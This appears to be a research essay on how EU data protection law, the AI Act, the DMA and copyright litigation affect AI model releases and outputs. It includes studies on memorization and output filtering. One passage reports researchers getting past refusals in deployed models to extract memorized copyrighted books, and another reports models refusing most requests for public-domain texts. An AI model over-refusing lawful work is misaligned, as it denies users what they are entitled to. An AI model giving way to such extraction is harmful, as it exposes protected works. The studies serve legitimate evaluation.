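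Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies, so it could account for much of the overall result. For example, if Meta had made a quarter of all the releases, it would account for about 24 of the 41 EU cases, and the other three companies together would have an EU rate of about 6%.

The percentages also give a minor update the same weight as a major new model. To see whether Europeans missed the best models, GovAI checked which model ranked highest at each point in time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. The UK never had to wait for the top model, and the EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was missing from the web app there.

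European developers could use Claude 3 Opus through the API from the same day as Americans, so the cause of the delay was specific to the consumer app. Data protection law is a plausible cause, because a company that runs a consumer app deals directly with individual users and their data. But a company might also delay an app for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing capacity.

Delays have become less common. GovAI found no publicly released model that was late or missing in the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. The 375 releases average about four a month. At that pace, if 11% of models were still late or missing in the EU, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing no cases there in five months. Chance is an even less likely explanation because companies now release models more often than in 2018. GovAI suggests that delays fell because companies' legal departments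 have matured and regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

The 2026 count excludes models that developers gave only to selected organizations, such as Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does, and the export order of June 2026 is an example.

The US is an imperfect baseline because all four companies are American and may launch at home first for ordinary business reasons. The same model might also have reached Canada or Australia late, and adding such countries to the dataset would show how much of the delay is specific to the EU. The method also cannot detect a launch that a company postponed everywhere because of European law, since the EU and US dates would be the same.

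### How the study assigned causes

GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release. It tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine others appear to have another main cause, such as limited computing capacity, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. That leaves three cases without a stated main cause.

News coverage has tended to omit the word "tentatively". In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute reports the 56 cases without that qualifier and quotes John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, who says that European regulation, "primarily the GDPR", led companies to delay or withhold models.

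At least 22 of the 56 attributions would have to be wrong for regulation not to be the main cause in most cases. Many of them could be wrong for the same reason, because public explanations of a company's decision come largely from the company, and a habit of blaming regulation would affect many cases at once.

Company statements are weak evidence because blaming a law is more comfortable than admitting that a product is unfinished or that the company chose to use scarce computing capacity elsewhere. Blaming the law can also put pressure on the people who enforce it. After Apple blamed the DMA for a missing feature in June 2026, EU officials received hundreds of emails from consumers who accused them of denying Europeans new technology, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in MacRumors' *Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU Over Siri AI Launch* (2026). Companies could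 occasionally have the opposite incentive, since admitting that a product may break the law could attract an investigation.

A regulator's account of a specific delay is better evidence, especially when it covers events before the launch date. In 2023, Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission that it planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU that week. Graham Doyle, the deputy commissioner, said the commission had received no detailed briefing and no data protection impact assessment, a document that sets out a product's privacy risks. The commission had sent Google further questions, and TRPlane quotes Doyle as saying that "therefore Bard will not be released this week".

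This account comes from the body that enforced the law, and it links the delay to a specific legal requirement. But the law was not necessarily the only cause, because Google might have avoided the delay by sending the documents earlier. OpenAI had already offered ChatGPT to Europeans for months under the same law, so the GDPR allowed chatbots in general. Its effect on release dates depended partly on how each company prepared.

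### Data protection law and the UK comparison

GovAI identifies data protection as the main regulatory barrier, particularly when companies train models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to face greater barriers than text models. This fits GovAI's explanation, since photographs and recordings often contain identifiable faces and voices, but the greater computing capacity these products need could also be a reason.

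Meta's decisions show how the law can affect a release indirectly. The company paused plans to train AI on its European and British users' content after pressure from privacy groups. It then said that without local information it could offer people only "a second-rate experience", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. By this account, data protection pressure affected what Meta could train on, and Meta then made a business judgment that the resulting assistant was not worth releasing, though another company might have released it.

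Meta also withheld a version of its Llama model that could process images as well as text, and described European privacy regulation as "unpredictable". This complaint concerns uncertainty about the rules, not a legal ban on the model. Regulators could reduce such delays by explaining the rules sooner, without changing them.

The UK is a test of this idea because it kept data protection law broadly similar to the EU's after leaving the bloc. GovAI thinks the EU's higher rate of delays is probably due to slower clarification of the rules and more aggressive enforcement, such as Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT.

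At best, the four-point gap between the EU and UK measures the effect of enforcing and explaining similar rules differently. It does not measure the effect of data protection law as a whole, because a model that the law kept out of both markets would add to both rates and leave the gap unchanged.

Even that interpretation is uncertain, because the UK differs from the EU in other ways. It is outside the DMA and the AI Act, and it is English-speaking, so a company has less reason to hold back an English-only product there. But a company may treat Europe as a single region and withhold a product from the UK because of a problem in the EU, which would make the gap too small.

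OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in late 2024, but it was still unavailable in both the EU and the UK in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The AI Act does not apply in the UK, so it cannot directly explain Sora's absence there. A barrier common to both markets, such as data protection law, or a decision to treat them as one market could explain both absences.

The studies would be more informative if, for each model that reached the EU late, they recorded whether it reached the UK on time, which features the company removed, and what each regulator had asked for. A model released on time in the UK but late in Ireland would be especially useful because both countries use English, so language could not easily explain the difference.

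### The AI Act before and after enforcement

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release. This is unsurprising, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period studied and were not yet enforceable.

OpenAI cited the Act in 2024, before those duties applied. The company may have been preparing early or using the Act as a convenient explanation, and a public statement is not enough to determine which.

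None of the four companies' public releases in early 2026 was delayed in the EU relative to the US, so the Act caused no such delays in those months. This is stronger evidence than most before-and-after tests provide. A falling trend could usually hide a law's effect because the numbers might have fallen further without the law, but the number of delays here could not have been lower than zero. The Act could still have affected releases that the companies postponed worldwide or abandoned.

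Smaller developers have also shown little visible reaction. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, 2026) found that explicit references to the Act remain rare on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. Developers who mention it on a model's page mainly claim compliance or assign responsibility to the model's users. Some claim the Act does not apply because theirs is not a general-purpose model. These statements don't show whether anyone changed or withheld a model, and a developer can comply without mentioning the Act.

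Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. A company might now delay a launch until its documents are complete, much as missing documents delayed Bard. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports a warning from GovAI's researchers that enforcement could create new barriers.

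If the AI Act causes delays, they should become more common in the EU after August 2026 but not in the UK, which has no equivalent law. Neither market had any cases earlier that year, which gives a clear baseline. An order restricting a particular model would be even easier to study, because the decision would be public and dated, with stated reasons.

Changes to other laws could complicate this test. Markeviciute reports that the European Parliament was considering the Digital Omnibus, a proposal meant to make data rules more workable for AI development. If it reduced delays caused by the GDPR while the AI Act created new ones, the total might not change. Researchers could partly separate the two laws' effects by looking at which kinds of models are delayed. Data protection seems to be a smaller barrier for text models, whereas the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to text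 as well as images and audio. New delays to text models only in the EU would therefore suggest that the AI Act was the cause.

### Apple Intelligence on iPhones and Macs

GovAI's dataset does not include Apple, whose products offer the best test of the DMA. The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems as gatekeeper platforms, but not the Mac's. Apple sells all three devices in the same countries, so the same data protection law and AI Act apply to them.

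The first case was Apple Intelligence, a set of features that included writing tools and a redesigned Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Android Authority's *Apple blesses its EU users with AI features* (2024) reported that Mac owners in the EU received it in US English in October 2024, but that iPhone and iPad owners there would have to wait until April. They got access in spring 2025 with a software update, iOS 18.4. Apple's release notice, quoted in *Apple Intelligence Available in EU* on Michael Tsai's blog, describes this as their first access to the features.

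The same update added French, German, Italian and Spanish. The technology blog Pixel Envy noticed the coincidence in *Apple Intelligence Is Coming to the E.U. In April* and questioned whether there was really a delay. Someone in Berlin who wanted to use the features in German may not have experienced a delay, because no German version existed before the spring.

Ireland helps to separate the effects of language and law. Silicon Republic's *Apple Intelligence is coming to the EU in April 2025* reported that Apple would support Irish English by December 2024, but iPhone owners in Ireland still had to wait until the spring. Macs in the EU already ran the features in US English, so Apple was willing to serve EU customers in a foreign language. Language explains why many Europeans would have waited anyway, but not why the features reached Macs before iPhones.

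The DMA still applied to the iPhone when the features arrived, so it had not made their release impossible. Apple might have spent the extra months on compliance work. It might also have decided that the legal risk was smaller than it first thought.

### Siri AI and the same contrast in 2026

On June 8, 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, a chatbot-style assistant that can use a user's personal information and carry out tasks across apps. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that the assistant would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU with that autumn's software, but would be available there on Macs and Vision Pro headsets. EU users could try the test version on a Mac in June, according to MacRumors' *How to Get iOS 27's New Siri AI* (2026).

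Macs in the EU received the same assistant, though not necessarily every feature withheld from iPhones there, such as the Siri mode in the iPhone's camera app. Apple mentioned no restrictions on Siri AI for EU Macs in its statement.

| Product | EU iPhones and iPads | EU Macs | iPhones in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence, late 2024 | Withheld | Available in US English | Available |
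| Apple Intelligence, after iOS 18.4 | Available | Available | Available |
| Siri AI, autumn 2026 | Withheld | Available | Available |

The pattern can be written as a difference-in-differences between devices and places, with 1 for available and 0 for withheld:

(EU iPhone − EU Mac) − (US iPhone − US Mac) = (0 − 1) − (1 − 1) = −1.

Comparing iPhones with Macs in the EU rules out causes that affect all Apple products there. The comparison with the US rules out ordinary differences between a phone and a computer, such as battery life or how deeply an assistant can reach into other apps. The cause must therefore apply to iPhones and iPads in the EU but not to Macs there or iPhones in the US. The DMA fits that description, but the GDPR and the AI Act do not, because they also apply to software on Macs.

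The contrast also makes an unfinished product an unlikely explanation. The new Siri had not been ready on time for Americans either, and Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million to settle an American lawsuit over its late launch, MacRumors reports. By the autumn, however, it was ready enough for American iPhones and European Macs.

In October, Apple added French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Korean to Siri AI. AppleInsider's *Siri AI expands to five more languages* (2026) reports that EU users were still excluded on the iPhone. This made language a less likely explanation for the exclusion, since iPhone users could now use the assistant in French outside the EU but not in France.

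The GDPR also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein through the European Economic Area, but Apple's statement defines the EU as its 27 member states and does not extend the restriction to those three countries. If iPhones there run Siri AI, data protection law is even less likely to be the reason for its absence in the EU. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026) lists Tap to Share, a payment-related feature for merchants, as unavailable throughout the European Economic Area, so its absence may have a different cause.

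Apple also withheld Siri AI in China while it worked through regulatory requirements, according to MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026), but it announced no exception for Macs there. China's filing rules apply to generative AI services on any device, whereas the DMA's duties depend on the platform. In both places, the products Apple held back match those the local rule covers.

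The lack of Siri AI on iPhones in the EU also affected other devices. Siri AI on the Apple Watch needs a paired iPhone that has it, so EU Watch owners cannot use it. In October, Apple cited this lack when it announced that it would not sell HomeView, its new smart home hub, in the EU. Developers in the EU also cannot test the new Siri features in their iPhone apps, which could leave European apps behind even after Apple releases the assistant there.

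This is very good grade 2 evidence. It cannot be grade 3 because the DMA was already in force when Apple announced both products, so there was no change to measure when the rule took effect.

### Legal necessity and company strategy

Apple and the Commission disagree about who is responsible for the missing feature. Apple argues that the Commission's interpretation of the DMA would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. An attacker who hijacked such an assistant could steal passwords or alter files. Apple proposed letting rival assistants use the same functions safely through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, and asked to introduce it over 18 months while Siri AI was already available.

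Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", and said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of finding a compliant solution. He argued that, with that exemption, no other AI agent would have an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* also quotes Regnier as saying that Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards.

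Both sides agree that Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and open the system to rivals later, and that the Commission refused. The DMA does not ban Siri AI, but the Commission will not accept a launch on the iPhone without access for rivals. The claims that the law prevented the launch and that it permits the launch are therefore both partly true, depending on whether the launch includes that access.

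Apple and the Commission mainly disagree about whether Apple could have provided safe access in time. Apple says it proposed a detailed solution and the Commission rejected it. A Commission official told the *Financial Times* that there was limited contact about the idea and that Apple supplied no concrete proposal or explanation of how the agent would work. The official also said that a delay could have given Siri AI at least two years to become entrenched before rivals could compete. A dated technical specification would help settle what Apple offered, and an independent security review could assess whether the risks justified an 18-month delay.

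Apple could also be withholding the assistant to avoid helping competitors, or in the hope that frustrated customers will persuade the EU to weaken the law. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, made a similar accusation in 2024, when she called Apple's decision to hold back Apple Intelligence a "stunning, open declaration" that this was another way of disabling competition.

The Mac contrast is consistent with either motive, because a company would withhold the feature from the devices it has to open to rivals whether it was worried about security or protecting its market position. Vestager's inference therefore goes too far. Apple's decision shows that it considers the duty burdensome, but the burden could be a security risk, engineering work or lost advantage over competitors.

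Under either explanation of Apple's motive, the company would probably have released Siri AI on European iPhones along with American ones if the DMA had not existed. The DMA, as the Commission enforces it, is therefore a likely cause of Siri AI's absence from European iPhones, even if Apple's decision was entirely strategic. It remains unproven that the law left Apple no reasonable alternative.

Apple has also withheld features with little or no AI from the EU. Apple (2025) said it had not brought iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, to the EU because it had found no secure way to offer the feature on other companies' devices. It also delayed two Maps features that store a user's location. This suggests that the DMA's effect on Siri AI comes from its rules on access for rivals and has little to do with AI itself.

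Google's Android system faces similar duties. According to the Commission official, changes that Google made to Android led the Commission to open a formal consultation on how the company could comply. If Google gives rival assistants deep access to Android phones without serious security problems, Apple's claim of necessity will look weaker. But Android and the iPhone have different security designs, so success on Android would not prove that the same solution would work on the iPhone.

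Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held talks at the end of June that a Commission spokesperson called "constructive". In October, Apple said it was still working with the EU but gave no release date. Going into December 2026, according to the latest reports, Siri AI is still available on Macs in the EU but not on iPhones or iPads.

### Whether features that arrive behave differently

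Neither GovAI's dataset nor the Apple cases show whether a model answers differently in the EU once it is available there. Lipphardt and colleagues tested models from different locations, including Germany, and found no differences that clearly corresponded to a law.

A difference in availability can easily be mistaken for a difference in behavior. Suppose a researcher asks Siri to find a restaurant that a friend mentioned in a message, first on an iPhone in Paris and then on one in New York. Siri finds it on the New York phone but not on the Paris phone, which has only the older Siri. The replies differ because the phones run different assistants under the same name, so the result does not show that Apple changed Siri AI's answers to comply with European law.

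Data protection law could have a subtler effect on answers. If Meta trains a model without posts from European users, the model may answer questions about European slang or local events less accurately. Any such gap would be in the model's weights, so an American who asked about a festival in Lyon would get the same poor answer as someone in France. To detect it, researchers would need to compare the model's answers about Europe with its answers to similar questions about places whose users' posts Meta did include.

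Siri AI on the Mac allows a more direct test of whether Apple changes the assistant's behavior in the EU. A researcher could send identical English requests from Macs in Dublin and London, using the same software version and settings and new accounts registered in each country. Some requests would involve personal data, such as finding an address in a message, while others would be placebo tasks, such as rewriting a paragraph. If Siri AI refused or limited only the personal-data tasks in Dublin, the restriction would affect its behavior as well as its availability. The DMA would be an unlikely cause because it doesn't cover the Mac, so the researcher would have to look for differences in how Apple applies data protection law in the two countries.

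## Copyright claims and the filtering of outputs

Copyright law seldom requires an AI company to install a filter. It makes the company liable for certain copies, and the company decides how to avoid making them. The pressure to change a model's answers therefore comes from lawsuits, possible damages and agreements between the parties. Even the EU's AI Act only requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law.

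Rights holders have sued most of the large developers, so it is hard to find comparison models that are free from copyright pressure. Public-domain books such as *Moby-Dick* can serve as placebo prompts instead, because anyone may reproduce them. If copyright pressure shapes a model's answers, the model should reproduce less of a protected book than of a public-domain book that it has memorized equally well.

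A company has reason to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted work even if it expects to win in court. Its main defense in the United States is fair use, which allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original. By early 2026, American judges had decided two cases about training language models. In both, they noted that the plaintiffs lacked compelling evidence of models reproducing their work, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). Preventing reproduction therefore helps a company defend its training. OpenAI argues in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed against The New York Times and other publishers, that its models rarely reproduce articles and that it trains them to refuse requests to do so.

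### Refusals, blocks and paraphrases

Companies mainly respond to copyright pressure with trained refusals, matching filters and paraphrase. A matching filter compares the model's answer with stored text and blocks the answer if too much of it matches.

| Response | Where it operates | How it appears in the data | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Weights | The model declines and mentions copyright, usually before quoting anything | Refuses a public-domain book, or claims to refuse and then quotes at length |
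| Matching filter | Service filter | The answer stops after a few words, or arrives empty with an error flag | Misses works that are not on its list, or blocks text that the user supplied |
| Paraphrase | Weights or system prompt | A summary with no long matching passage | Gives a summary when the user needed a lawful short quotation |

A study that counts only refusals will miss cases where the model paraphrases the text instead. Counting only matching text does not show whether a refusal, a paraphrase or something else prevented a match. A match may also be absent for reasons unrelated to copyright, since a model that never memorized a book cannot recite it and may invent a plausible passage instead.

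Companies can also keep works out of the training data. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it used a blocklist to exclude the publishers' websites. A model should be unable to reproduce an article excluded this way, even with every output filter turned off, unless the training data included a copy from another site.

Web search gives chatbots another way to copy, because they can fetch an article and repeat it without having memorized it. In the Times case, the Wikimedia Foundation told the court that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use but reproducing fetched pages in answers likely is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Evaluators should therefore turn search off when testing memorization, and test copying through search separately.

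### Protected and public-domain books

Early studies measured copying without a control. Karamolegkou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Copyright Violations and Large Language Models*, prompted models for passages from best-selling books and set a threshold of 50 words, based on common practice in quotation. GPT-3.5 and Claude exceeded it on average, and models reproduced more text from books with more editions and reader reviews. But the study had no public-domain books for comparison, so a low score could mean either that a model suppressed text it had memorized or that it had not memorized the text.

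In *LLMs and Memorization*, Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024) tested seven models on 20 copyrighted books and 20 public-domain ones. They used requests that an ordinary user might make, along with some simple attempts at evasion. They counted every passage of more than 160 characters that matched the book, allowing for isolated word changes such as British and American spellings.

The 160-character threshold comes from a German law on user-generated content, which presumes under certain conditions that copies up to that length are lawful. A longer copy loses this presumption but may still be a lawful quotation. A shorter copy can still infringe, because European law has no general exception for small amounts. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to count long copies, but not to count infringements.

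For each model, Mueller and colleagues calculated a ratio:

Copyright discrimination ratio = characters reproduced per protected book / characters reproduced per public-domain book

A ratio near 0 means the model reproduced far less protected text, and a ratio of 1 means it treated both groups alike. The table also gives refusal rates, which the researchers got by hand-labeling a sample of answers. These models are now several generations old.

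| Model | Characters per protected book | Characters per public-domain book | Ratio | Refusals, protected | Refusals, public domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 775 | 33,034 | 0.023 | 73.6% | 19.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62 | 2,716 | 0.023 | 96.0% | 91.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 697 | 1,899 | 0.367 | 44.1% | 11.5% |
| Vicuna | 522 | 3,447 | 0.151 | 0% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 4 | 159 | 0.022 | 0% | 0% |
| Luminous | 6 | 218 | 0.028 | 35.7% | 32.8% |
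| OpenGPT-X | 0.3 | 0 | None | 4.4% | 4.5% |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had the same ratio but behaved very differently. GPT-4 refused most requests for protected books and usually supplied public-domain ones. GPT-3.5 refused almost everything, so its refusals barely depended on whether a book was under copyright.

One weakness of the ratio is that a model can reproduce much more public-domain text than copyrighted text without any sign of a copyright safeguard. Neither Alpaca nor Vicuna ever refused in the labeled sample, yet Vicuna reproduced over six times as much public-domain text. Alpaca also reproduced much more, but its ratio is very uncertain because it copied so little. The likely reason for the difference is that free books appear on many more websites, so models memorize them better.

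The refusal rates are better evidence of a safeguard, because a model can refuse a request whether or not it has memorized the book. GPT-4's gap of about 55 percentage points between the two groups is hard to explain by memorization, especially as its refusals usually cited copyright. This is grade 2 evidence, since company policy or concern for reputation could still explain the gap.

### What changed during 2023

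Mueller and colleagues also compared versions of OpenAI's models from different dates, so theirs is the closest available study to a before-and-after measurement. The figures are again the number of characters reproduced per book.

| Version | Protected | Public domain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 2,413 | 27,589 | 0.087 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 2,895 | 25,390 | 0.114 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 62 | 2,716 | 0.023 |
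| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3,324 | 23,199 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 775 | 33,034 | 0.023 |

Between June and November, GPT-4's copying of protected books fell by 77%, while its copying of public-domain books rose by 42%. Neither general caution nor weaker memorization would produce both changes. GPT-3.5 changed much less selectively, with its copying falling by 98% for protected books and 89% for public-domain books.

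Changes in copying are better compared proportionally, because a refusal or filter removes a share of what the model would otherwise have copied. Relative to public-domain text, copying of protected text fell by about 84% in GPT-4 and 80% in GPT-3.5. The choice of scale matters a great deal for GPT-3.5, whose copying fell by about 2,800 characters per protected book and 22,700 per public-domain book. An absolute comparison would suggest that OpenAI had restricted the public-domain books more.

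The Times lawsuit cannot easily explain this change, because the newspaper sued on December 27, 2023, seven weeks after the November versions. OpenAI might have expected the suit, since the Times had opted out of its web crawling in August, according to OpenAI's public reply. Authors had begun suing the company over books that summer, so their suits are a more plausible cause. But other things could have changed over the five-month window, and the study has no dated versions from other developers to show whether the whole industry changed.

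OpenAI also seems to have changed its method. Answers that cut off after a few words, a sign of a filter, were common in the June versions, but the researchers found only seven in their main evaluation of the November versions. By then, refusals that mentioned copyright were frequent. Earlier research that Mueller and colleagues cite reported similar interruptions in the spring of 2023, before the authors' suits, so those suits cannot be why OpenAI first built a filter.

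### The Times articles and OpenAI's filter

When the New York Times sued, it submitted a list of 100 articles as examples of text that GPT-4 had memorized (The New York Times, 2023). The list gave researchers a fixed set of works with a known date. In *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024), Freeman, Rippe and colleagues tested models on 99 of those articles, 100 other Times articles from 2022 or earlier, and 90 published after the models' training had ended. The table shows how often the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. Each range covers three ways of asking.

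| Articles | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the lawsuit | 52–69% | 36–73% |
| Other articles, 2022 or earlier | 3–4% | 15–83% |
| Published after training | 0–1% | 7–66% |

GPT-4's restrictions applied almost entirely to the articles named in the lawsuit. Claude's did not, and in two of the three tests it declined the other old articles more often than the named ones. It is therefore unlikely that the named articles' subjects or style would make models in general refuse them.

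Freeman and colleagues found further signs of a filter when they supplied a passage and asked the model to repeat it. Blocked answers took longer, and the API returned a flag. The filter missed a Times article about Israel's COVID-19 vaccination campaign, and it blocked material from a documentary about Pope Francis that no Times article had quoted.

These exceptions suggest that OpenAI compiled a list of works its models were likely to recite, rather than banning the Times's work as such. The newspaper had picked its hundred articles because GPT-4 reproduced them, so they would overlap with OpenAI's list even if the company had never read the complaint. Freeman and colleagues think OpenAI's filtering was probably a response to litigation, but they have no measurements from before the suit to support this.

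A fairer comparison would use articles that GPT-4 had memorized equally well but that the Times did not name in its lawsuit. Researchers could look for them with an open-weight model trained on similar web pages, since both models will tend to memorize articles that many sites copied. If OpenAI's service blocked the named articles far more often than the others, the lawsuit would be a much more likely cause.

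Freeman and colleagues could not reproduce the Times's claim that GPT-4 returned near-exact copies about 2,000 characters long. Among the answers that got through, the longest matching passage averaged between 56 and 70 characters for the named articles. OpenAI may have tightened its safeguards after the suit, but the researchers may also have lacked details of how the newspaper obtained its examples, so the difference is not a reliable before-and-after result.

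They also argue that by using a content filter, a developer implicitly admits that its model produces infringing text. That claim is too strong for their repetition test, in which the user supplies the passage. A blocked response in that test shows that OpenAI's filter detects the text, but the model's weights may not contain it.

### Safeguards and memorization in four deployed systems

Ahmed and colleagues provide stronger evidence that safeguards can hide memorized text without removing it. In August and September 2025, they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on 13 books, 11 of them under US copyright. The tests measured whether a determined person could recover long passages, not what ordinary users see.

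Claude and GPT-4.1 initially refused to continue the books, while Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. After getting past the refusals, the researchers recovered nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude but only about 4% from GPT-4.1. They recovered more than 70% of it from each of Gemini and Grok. Most experiments on protected books recovered 10% or less, so these results do not mean that the systems could recite any book on request.

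GPT-4.1 typically refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. Further tests recovered text from later chapters, so the refusal had concealed memorized text. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs, and none of the models could continue it. This supports their conclusion that the long matches came from memory.

Ahmed and colleagues decline to rank the systems, because they used different settings for each and tested few books. The results also can't show whether the safeguards apply only to copyrighted works. The study included only two public-domain books, and the researchers chose most of the titles because another model had memorized them well.

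Ordinary use seems to produce very little copying. An expert hired by OpenAI found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' articles in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 0.00012%. The publishers' own experts found similarly low rates, according to OpenAI's brief. In the separate case brought by book authors, OpenAI (2026) puts the figure at no more than 0.00007% of conversations.

These figures come from a party to the lawsuits, and they don't measure how often the safeguards fail when someone asks for protected text, which researchers need to know to judge them. Most people never ask ChatGPT for the text of an article. If only 2,000 of the 20 million conversations included such a request, the 24 copies would be 1.2% of the relevant conversations, ten thousand times the reported rate.

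The sample is also in dispute. The New York Times (2026) asked the court in July to stop OpenAI from relying on it, arguing that the company had failed to preserve output logs. Even a complete and dated sample of this size would provide little evidence of the lawsuit's effect. If a date split the conversations in half, with 16 of the 24 copies before it and 8 after, a difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

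### Lawsuits and rulings as natural experiments

Several events have a known date and affect identifiable works, but no published study appears to have measured a model's copying before and after any of them. The Times lawsuit has the best list of works for such a study. Its main weakness is the missing record of copying from 2023, which only OpenAI's logs or old model versions could now supply. Fortune (2024) reported on January 8, 2024, that OpenAI called such copying a "rare bug" that it was "working to drive to zero". A fall in copying after that date could therefore be a response to the suit or a result of work already under way.

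In January 2025, the music publishers suing Anthropic in *Concord v. Anthropic* reached an agreement with the company that is closer to an explicit rule. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. Because the agreement preserved safeguards already in place, it gives no reason to expect a drop in copying that month. A more useful test is whether each later Claude model avoids reproducing the publishers' lyrics at least as well as the earlier ones. Book passages would be a useful comparison, since the case concerns lyrics.

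Logs for such a test may exist. Anthropic offered to produce five million pairs of prompts and answers in the case, according to a letter to the court from OpenAI (2025). Researchers would have to decide which answers count, because asking for a famous song's lyrics is different from asking for a new song and receiving familiar lines. The judge has had a similar difficulty and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

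OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 changed much faster. At launch, it let users generate protected characters unless the owner objected. Days later, in October 2025, OpenAI said it would move toward requiring the owner's permission. No court had ordered this, so the change would reflect the combined effect of complaints and legal risk. The original policy was in place so briefly that researchers would have to rely on videos and refusals that users had saved. People share striking videos more often than failed requests, which would make the early system look more permissive than it was.

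In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for the German music rights organization GEMA against OpenAI over song lyrics. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the court treated both the outputs and the memorized text inside the model as possible infringing copies, and that the ruling was under appeal when they wrote. If that reasoning stands, filtering outputs would not be enough, and OpenAI would need to license the lyrics, remove them from the weights or withdraw the model from Germany. A test that measured only whether refusals increased could miss any of these changes.

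A second Munich ruling allows a better experiment. On July 31, 2026, the court barred the American music generator Suno from producing outputs that closely imitate six German songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. The songs include "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young" (ntv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen*, 2026). Researchers could pair each song with an equally famous one that the order does not name. If imitation fell more for the named song in all six pairs, the one-sided p-value would be 1/64, or about 0.016.

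GEMA probably chose songs that Suno imitated well, so the paired songs would need to be ones it imitated equally well. The test also has to wait until the order is in force, which an appeal might delay. Testing from both Germany and Britain would help show whether Suno complied only in Germany. The Munich court's view that the model itself contains copies contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, as The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) points out.

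Rulings that favor AI companies allow the opposite test. In September 2026, an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of some claims about an AI coding model in *Doe v. GitHub*, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). If fear of liability sustains a filter, a company might relax it after a clear victory. If the company left the filter unchanged, that would be only weak evidence against a legal cause, as it is when any rule is withdrawn.

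The largest American test, the Times case, is still undecided. Rijo reports that the judge had not ruled on fair use by early November 2026. Researchers can therefore start collecting model answers now, before the ruling.

### Causes other than litigation

Companies have technical and commercial reasons to reduce copying. OpenAI's description of it as a bug is convenient but plausible, since a model that recites its training data is often not giving users what they want. Jane Friedman's *OpenAI hits back at the New York Times* quotes the company as saying in its reply to the lawsuit that it already had "measures in place to limit inadvertent memorization". But a purely technical effort should also reduce the copying of public-domain books such as *Moby-Dick*. GPT-4's copying of public-domain books increased in late 2023, which suggests that OpenAI was also distinguishing between works by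 their legal status.

The effect of reputation is harder to separate from the effect of the law. Newspapers report a lawsuit and its embarrassing examples on the same day, and both give a company reason to protect the same works. A copying scandal that didn't lead to a legal claim would help separate the two, particularly if the work's license clearly allowed copying. If the company blocked that work too, concern for its image would be the better explanation.

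Licensing deals might allow ChatGPT to show longer extracts from a publisher's articles, or require OpenAI to protect them more strictly. OpenAI has made partnerships with news organizations since 2023, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. Copyright law partly explains these deals, because a publisher with no plausible legal claim would have less to sell. But any change in answers should appear when the contract takes effect, which may be months before or after a lawsuit.

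### The cost of blocking lawful text

Copyright safeguards can also block text that people are free to use. In Mueller and colleagues' sample, GPT-4 refused 19% of the requests for public-domain books. GPT-3.5 refused 91%, which made it almost useless for quoting old literature. GPT-4 sometimes gave a book's correct publication date but still described the book as copyrighted.

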